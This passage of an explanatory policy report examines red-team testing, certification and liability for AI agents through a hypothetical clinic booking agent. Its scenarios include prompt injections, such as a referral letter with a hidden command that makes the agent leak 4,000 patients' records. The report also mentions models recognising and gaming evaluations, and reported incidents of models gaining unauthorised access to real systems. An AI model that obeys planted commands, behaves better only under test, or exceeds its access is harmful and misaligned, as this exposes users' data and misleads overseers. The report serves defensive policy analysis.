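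Real attackers also adapt. Suppose the agent obeys a hidden command only if it appears in a cancellation notice written in Portuguese, and one command in 2,000 in the vendor's collection fits that description. The vendor has about a 61% chance of missing the flaw in 1,000 random attempts. An attacker who notices that the agent handles Portuguese slightly differently can try more messages of that kind until one works, then use it on every appointment in the calendar. That attacker's success rate is then close to 100%, compared with 0.05% across the vendor's collection.

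A good red team adapts as a determined attacker would, so its results are more relevant to that threat. But each attempt depends on the last, so the formula no longer applies, and the report should describe the testers' effort instead. If two experienced testers with access to the agent's full instructions spent two weeks trying to make it cancel a stranger's appointment and failed, that is more reassuring than 1,000 failed automated attacks. An attacker with a better idea or more time might still succeed.

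Testers may also be measuring behaviour that the model shows only in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If the booking agent behaves better when it recognises a test, more attempts of the same kind won't correct the error.

### When a certificate goes out of date

A perfect test of today's agent could be misleading next month. Any of these changes might be enough:

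- **A model update.** The developer installs a newer model that understands patients better. It also obeys a hidden command that the old one ignored, and the 1,000 earlier failures don't reveal this.
- **A new tool.** The clinic lets the agent send text messages. An attack that could previously spoil one booking can now send a fraudulent link to every patient, even if it succeeds no more often than before.
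- **A changed prompt.** The manager tells the agent to be flexible with patients who are upset. An attacker pretends to be in tears and gets a stranger's appointment details. Nobody has touched the software.

The schemes deal with this problem by repeating the work at fixed intervals, after important changes, or both. If the agent changes once a month, they compare as follows:

| When somebody tests again | What the clinic gets | What it can miss |
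|---|---|---|
| Every year | A test of one version in 12 | Up to a year of changes and new attacks |
| Every quarter, as under AIUC-1 | A test of one version in three | A flaw introduced just after a test, for up to three months |
| After each important change | A test of every version that somebody reports as importantly different | Small or unreported changes, and new attacks on an unchanged agent |

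A one-year certificate for one of the most advanced models can become outdated well before it expires. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and METR (2026) agreed in May. But when METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in November, it concluded that newer models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July, when a one-year certificate issued in February would still have had seven months to run. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research between the two reports.

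Retesting after changes is better in principle, but somebody has to decide which changes matter. The EU's rule exempts changes that the developer planned and described in the first assessment. A developer may not know that the clinic has rewritten the agent's instructions, and the clinic may not think of a friendlier tone as a security change.

The clinic would do best to combine these approaches. After every change, including a new prompt, software could repeat a few hundred recorded attacks overnight. Human testers could return to try new attacks whenever the agent gets a new tool or a different model, and at least once a year. The vendor should keep some of the recorded attacks secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the agent to pass a familiar set. Cotra notes a similar problem with alignment tests, where it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models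 to game them.

### Are flawed outside checks worth having?

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, warns that badly designed assessment can overlook the most important ways in which AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

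Each warning implies a condition for useful assessment. An assessor has to test for serious damage, for example by trying to make the booking agent delete bookings, not just checking whether it is polite. The assessor also has to consider the people who use or depend on the system. The Illinois audit concentrates on catastrophes, so it would probably miss the patient whose appointment was cancelled. Finally, the result shouldn't shield a careless company, as California's certificates would have done under the March 2025 draft.

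Few assessments will meet all these conditions soon. The case for doing them anyway is that companies would otherwise usually check themselves, and they make mistakes that outsiders can catch. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small. It would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it hadn't had other evidence about the model, including its own tests.

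*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more serious example. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

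Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing to show its records to METR, so the discovery didn't depend on METR being a perfect auditor. But outsiders can also introduce errors. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where the models had been told they had no internet access but a faulty setup had given it to them.

Gujarat's old audits show that an outside check can be worth little if the auditor has more to gain from pleasing the client than from telling the truth. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and mostly gave them only a cursory look. But if the clinic trusted an equally poor certificate and stopped checking cancellations by hand, its patients would be worse off than with no certificate.

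## Who answers for harm when several parties share a deployed model

A certificate rarely moves the duty to pay for harm from the developer or the clinic to anybody else. In December 2026 the schemes described so far compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who approves the tester | Who must hire one | What the result does in court | What stays with the developer and deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's March 2025 draft (abandoned) | The Attorney General approves certifiers, and they certify vendors | Nobody | Defeats injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Very little |
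| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 (starting 2027 to 2029) | A state agency registers auditors and designates IVOs | Nobody | Counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case, if the audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 | Ordinary care by both |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Nobody | The largest frontier developers | No stated effect | The developer's safety framework, and ordinary care by both |
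| House draft and FRONTIER Act (not law) | A federal official licenses IVOs | The largest frontier developers | Protects the IVO from most lawsuits | The developer's safety duties; most deployers have no new ones |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Nobody | Six companies have promised to | No stated effect | All existing duties |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | A national authority | Developers of some biometric systems and some regulated products | Allows the sale, but gives no defence against injured people | The developer monitors and corrects the system; the deployer oversees its use |
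| AI TAP and CREST | The AI Verify Foundation or CREST | Nobody | May show that the buyer chose its tester carefully | All existing duties |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A national accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | May show good management | All existing duties |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | May show that the agent resisted certain attacks | All existing duties |

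Only the abandoned Californian draft would have ended an injured person's claim against a careless developer or deployer. So when an agent causes harm, the general law on negligence, defective products and personal data determines who must pay the victims. Contracts then largely determine how the companies divide the cost.

### The stolen patient records

Suppose that in January 2027 the clinic buys a finished booking agent that can read and change the calendar. In February it pays a security vendor $80,000 to attack the agent. The vendor reports that the agent resisted every hidden command, so the clinic puts the agent on its website.

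In April the manager connects the agent to the patient records so that it can tell patients whether their test results are back. Nobody tests the agent again. In June an attacker uploads a referral letter containing a hidden command, and the agent sends him the records of 4,000 patients. He opens credit accounts in some of their names and threatens to publish the rest.

The companies' emails and contracts later show the following:

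| | What it controlled | What it knew | What it had promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Which data the agent could read, and whether to test it again | The vendor's report covered only the calendar | To keep patients' records confidential, and to give the agent no more access than it needed |
| Developer | The model, and the filter meant to stop hidden commands | In early May another customer had got a command past the filter in an attached letter | To warn customers about serious weaknesses within ten days |
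| Vendor | Which attacks it tried, and what it wrote in the report | Its testers had run out of time and tried no attachments | To test both messages and attachments |

The clinic made the worst mistake by giving the agent access to every record when it could have let the agent see only whether a result had arrived. The clinic's February test, which covered only the calendar, was also out of date by then.

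The filter was already weak in February. If the vendor had tested attachments as promised, it would probably have found the weakness before the clinic connected anything. This counts against the vendor, which will argue that the case should end because it never tested an agent with access to patient records. The patients would still have to show that the clinic would have acted on the finding.

The developer didn't choose to open the records, but it kept quiet for a month about a weakness it had promised to report. A warning in May would have given the clinic time to switch off attachments.

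### If the clinic is in Rotterdam

The AI Act matters little here because a booking agent probably isn't high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems won't have started by June 2027. The patients would rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

Under the GDPR, the clinic is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the records. If the developer runs the agent on its own servers, it is a "processor", which handles the records on the clinic's behalf. Both must keep the data reasonably secure. A patient can claim for distress as well as financial loss, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough. It also ruled that the controller must prove that its security was adequate.

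If the clinic and the developer are both responsible for the leak, each owes the patient her whole loss. She can collect everything from whichever is easier to sue, and that company can then recover the other's share. The GDPR probably doesn't apply to the vendor, which tested a copy of the agent with invented patients and never handled the stolen records. To sue the vendor, she would have to use Dutch negligence law.

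The EU's new Product Liability Directive could also apply to the developer. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Under the directive, the maker of a defective product must compensate the people it injures, even if the maker was careful. Unlike the old directive from 1985, it expressly treats software as a product. If the clinic had bought the agent in November 2026, the old directive would apply, and the clinic's lawyers could spend a long time arguing about whether an AI agent is a product.

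The new directive would help only some of the patients, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data, but not data theft. A patient whose doctor diagnoses an anxiety disorder after the leak could claim under the directive, while one who is worried but not ill would have to rely on the GDPR.

The patient with the anxiety disorder would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her illness. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

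- If she has a plausible case, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as the May complaint. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective, although the developer can try to rebut this.
- The court can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult and a defect is likely.
- The developer can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the attacker who exploited the defect.
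- No clause in the developer's contract with the clinic can limit her claim.

The developer can't use a voluntary certificate as a defence either. Its better argument is that it sold a safe booking agent and the clinic turned it into something else. That argument fails if the developer should have expected clinics to connect their records, as it probably should have. But if the connection was a "substantial modification" that the developer hadn't foreseen and that created a new danger, the clinic could become liable as if it had made the product. Article 25 of the AI Act changes a deployer's role in a similar way, but only for high-risk systems.

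The vendor is outside the directive because it sold a service. If it had also sold the filter that failed, it could be liable as the maker of a defective component, which is another reason for a vendor to think carefully before selling both defences and tests.

### If the clinic is in California

In California the patients would sue all three companies for negligence. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The clinic therefore could not defend itself by saying that the agent sent out medical records without anyone telling it to.

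According to the law firm Baker Botts, some AI developers had tried to use this defence. The bill's author called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. It is also quite narrow. The patients still have to prove that each company was careless and that its carelessness caused their losses. The companies can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was more to blame.

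In this case the clinic can hardly call the attack unforeseeable, because it had paid a vendor to look for hidden commands. It can still point to the developer's silence in May, though the developer can argue that the clinic chose to open every record. AB 316 may not cover the vendor, which arguably only tested the agent, but either way the vendor's liability depends on what its testers did.

Suppose the jury finds that the patients suffered $6 million in economic losses, such as stolen money and the cost of therapy, and $4 million in non-economic losses, such as distress. It puts 50% of the fault on the clinic, 30% on the developer and 20% on the vendor. California treats the two kinds of loss differently under Proposition 51, which voters approved in 1986:

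- Each company is liable for all the economic damages. The patients can collect the full $6 million from any of them, or some from each, but never more than $6 million in total.
- Each company owes only its own share of the non-economic damages: $2 million for the clinic, $1.2 million for the developer and $800,000 for the vendor.

The patients could therefore collect up to $8 million from the clinic, $7.2 million from the developer or $6.8 million from the vendor. If the vendor has no money or insurance, the patients lose its $800,000 share of the non-economic damages but can still collect all $6 million of economic damages from the other two.

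A jury could also assign some of the fault to the attacker. A California appeal court allowed this in *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), where a bar with poor security owed only its own share of a customer's non-economic damages after a stranger attacked her. If the attacker here got 40% of the fault, the patients could collect only $2.4 million of their $4 million in non-economic damages, unless the police found him and he could pay. They could still collect all $6 million of their economic damages from the companies.

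The claim against the vendor is the weakest of the three. Under *Bily*, patients who lost only money probably can't sue a tester they never hired, and *Hanberry* applies only to those who suffered physical injury. If the court decided that the vendor owed the patients nothing, the jury would have to divide the fault between the clinic and the developer. If their shares stayed in the same proportion, the clinic would bear 62.5% of the fault and owe $2.5 million of the non-economic damages, and the developer would bear 37.5% and owe $1.5 million.

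The figures also depend on how the court classifies the claim. Proposition 51 covers lawsuits for personal injury, property damage and wrongful death, so a company might have to pay all the damages if a court decided that stolen records fell outside those categories. California's medical privacy law lets a patient claim $1,000 from anyone who negligently released her medical information, even if she can't prove a loss. Claims from 4,000 patients could total $4 million.

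### Who ends up paying

The patients may collect the money from one company because it is easy to find or well insured. A company that pays more than its share of the economic damages can ask the others to repay it according to their fault. If nothing else affected the split, the clinic would end up paying $5 million of the $10 million, the developer $3 million and the vendor $2 million.

But the vendor's contract with the clinic limits the vendor's liability to its $80,000 fee. Suppose the limit covers every claim the clinic could make, including a claim for repayment. The patients collect all their economic damages from the clinic, and they collect from each company its share of the non-economic damages.

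1. The clinic pays the patients $8 million, the developer pays them $1.2 million and the vendor pays them $800,000.
2. The clinic asks the developer for 30% of the economic damages, and gets $1.8 million.
3. It asks the vendor for 20%, which is $1.2 million, but gets only $80,000.

The result changes if the patients collect their economic damages from the developer. The developer never signed the vendor's contract, so the limit doesn't apply to it, and it can recover the full $1.2 million.

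| Final cost | Clinic | Developer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays by fault | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Patients collect economic damages from the clinic | $6.12 million | $3 million | $880,000 |
| Patients collect economic damages from the developer | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |

The patients receive $10 million in every row, because a contract between the clinic and the vendor can't limit what the vendor owes the patients. The clinic loses $1.12 million only if the patients collect from it, and that loss results from a clause the manager may never have read.

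A vendor has a good reason to want the limit. If one test in 50 led to a $2 million bill, the average cost would be $40,000 per test, half of this vendor's fee. It would have to charge much more, buy more insurance or stop testing medical agents. But a limit equal to the fee is very low for a job meant to protect thousands of patients' records. The clinic could ask for a $2 million limit for data breaches, backed by insurance. That would have covered the whole $1.2 million.

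The limit might also fail because the vendor's report said the agent had resisted hidden commands in attachments, although nobody had tried any. If the manager who signed the report simply failed to check, that is carelessness, and the limit should hold. If the manager knew, it is fraud, and California law doesn't let a company limit its liability for fraud by contract.

An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, can shift even more money than a limit, and a developer may put one in its standard terms. If the clinic had agreed to indemnify the developer against every claim involving patient data, and a court enforced that promise in full, the clinic would also pay the developer's $3 million. Its total would be $9.12 million, though it was responsible for half the fault. California courts usually want clear wording before they make one company pay for another's active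 carelessness, so the indemnity might not cover the developer in full.

These agreements can indirectly hurt the patients by bankrupting the clinic. Suppose the clinic has only $2 million of insurance. The patients could collect the clinic's share of the non-economic damages from that insurance and the $6 million from the developer. The clinic then couldn't repay the $3 million it owed the developer. A California court would probably divide that $3 million between the developer and the vendor according to their fault, so the developer would pay $4.8 million in total and the vendor $3.2 million. Developers therefore have a financial reason to insist that small clinics buy enough insurance.

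### Colorado's rule for discrimination

Colorado is one of the few states with a law on how a developer and a deployer should divide fault, but the law wouldn't cover the stolen records. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader 2024 act that regulated "high-risk" AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

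The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, education, home, loan, insurance, health care or public services. It gives the two companies different duties:

- The developer must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, its known limits and how people should review its decisions. It must also give notice of important updates.
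- The deployer must tell people that it uses the system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days, help her correct wrong data and offer a human review if that is commercially reasonable.

Both must keep records for at least three years. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, and must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation.

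Routine scheduling doesn't count as an important decision, so a normal booking agent is outside the law. If federal health privacy law covers clinics and their suppliers, they are also exempt from most of these duties, except in employment decisions. A clinic must still give its patients a general notice that it uses such technology.

The part on liability applies only to claims of illegal discrimination. Suppose a Colorado clinic buys software to rank applicants for nursing jobs, and the software marks down older applicants. A court would divide the fault between the developer and the clinic according to what each did wrong. The developer would be liable only if the clinic used the software in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. Holland & Knight (2026) describe this limit as a shield for developers against "off-label" uses.

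Colorado also restricts indemnities in these cases. A contract term that made the clinic pay for the developer's own discrimination would be void. The developer could still enforce it if the clinic had used the software for something else and the developer had supplied the required documents. Either company can buy insurance against such claims.

The ban on indemnities gives each company a reason to fix its own faults, because it can't make the other pay for them. A similar rule for data breaches would have stopped the developer from passing its $3 million to the clinic. It would also have made bargaining less flexible, which could be a problem if the clinic had accepted more risk in return for a lower price.

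The Colorado General Assembly also specified that complying with the law is not a defence to a claim under any other law. A developer that supplied every required document could still be liable for selling a biased system.

### Tables that assign the work

Companies often try to prevent such disputes with a shared-responsibility table, which lists security tasks and who should do each one. Cloud computing companies made these tables popular. The host might secure the building and servers, while the customer decides which employees can log in. The Cloud Security Alliance, which runs the public register that displays AIUC-1 marks, published a version for AI, the AI Controls Matrix, in 2025. It lists 243 controls and which companies in the supply chain are responsible for each.

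A small table for the booking agent might look like this:

| Task | Developer | Clinic | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block hidden commands | Builds and updates the filter | Installs the updates | Attacks the filter |
| Limit what the agent can read | Provides the settings | Chooses the settings | Tries to get past them |
| Test before launch | Supplies a test copy | Hires the vendor | Does the test |
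| Report new weaknesses | Warns the clinic | Acts on the warning | Reports what it finds |
| Test again after a change in access | | | |

The table is useful mainly because of its empty row. If the manager had filled it in before launch, someone would have had to decide in April whether the agent needed another test. Tables like this also help with more ordinary misunderstandings, such as a clinic assuming that its supplier deletes old accounts.

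But the table wouldn't settle who has to pay. The patients never agreed to it, so the companies can't use it to take away a patient's claim against the clinic. It also doesn't record how well anyone did the work. The vendor was responsible for attacking the filter and did so, but badly. When two companies share a task, both can be careless. The table doesn't list every reasonable precaution either, and a clinic can't defend an obvious mistake by pointing out that the table didn't cover it.

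A court could treat the table as evidence of what each company expected of the others. If the table gave the developer the job of warning customers, the developer would struggle to argue that it did not know the clinic was relying on it. The companies can also make the table part of their contracts, so that missing a task is a breach. They still need separate clauses on indemnities, liability limits and insurance to decide who pays for the breach.

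### What a certificate could change

People disagree about whether certification should reduce a company's liability. Under Fathom's plan in October 2025, as Axios described it, companies would seek certification in one area of risk, such as children's safety, and get some protection from liability in return. In the clinic's case, a certificate for children's safety clearly shouldn't affect a claim over stolen records. Suppose instead that an approved certifier had certified the booking agent for security in February and the certificate was still in force in June.

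Under the shield in California's March 2025 draft, the certificate would have blocked the patients' negligence claims for injury against all three companies, leaving the patients to bear those losses themselves.

The rebuttable presumption that replaced the shield would have protected only the developer. The patients could probably have overcome it with the developer's emails from May. If they never got those emails and the developer escaped liability, the clinic and the vendor would have had to cover its $3 million share. The clinic would have owed about $2.86 million of the non-economic damages and the vendor about $1.14 million, in the same proportions as before, and each would have been liable for all the economic damages. So the presumption could have cost the clinic and the vendor more than it cost the patients, as long as both companies could pay.

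Legislators could also protect the tester, as the House draft of June 2026 would have protected IVOs. If similar protection covered the vendor and this kind of leak, the patients would probably lose the vendor's $800,000 of non-economic damages, and the clinic and the developer would have to pay the vendor's $1.2 million share of the economic damages.

The case for legal protection is stronger than these figures suggest. If the developer had warned the clinic in May, but two days late, and the jury had assigned it only 5% of the fault, the developer could still have had to pay the patients all $6 million of economic damages and then try to recover most of it from a clinic with no money. A careful developer might reasonably refuse to sell to small clinics on those terms.

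The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that no certification can anticipate every risk of a complex system operating in an open-ended environment. The clinic's incident is an example, because the certifier in February could not have examined a connection that the manager made in April. The committee preferred to set clear standards but keep companies liable if they failed to take proper care.

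A good certificate can already save the developer money without special protection. If damages are $10 million and a thorough audit led the jury to put 20% of the fault on the developer instead of 30%, the developer would save $1 million. An audit that left out attachments would save it much less. If an audit recorded the weakness and the developer then kept quiet about it, the audit could increase the developer's share of the fault. Developers therefore have a reason to buy a demanding audit, which the 2025 shield would not have given them.

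A legislature that still wanted to reward certification could choose a milder measure than a liability shield, making certified developers and testers liable only for their own share of economic damages, as they already are for non-economic damages. If the clinic had only $2 million of insurance, the patients would get $2 million from the clinic, $3 million from the developer and $2 million from the vendor, leaving $3 million uncompensated. They could collect the full $10 million if the law also required the clinic to carry $5 million of insurance before connecting an agent to patient records.
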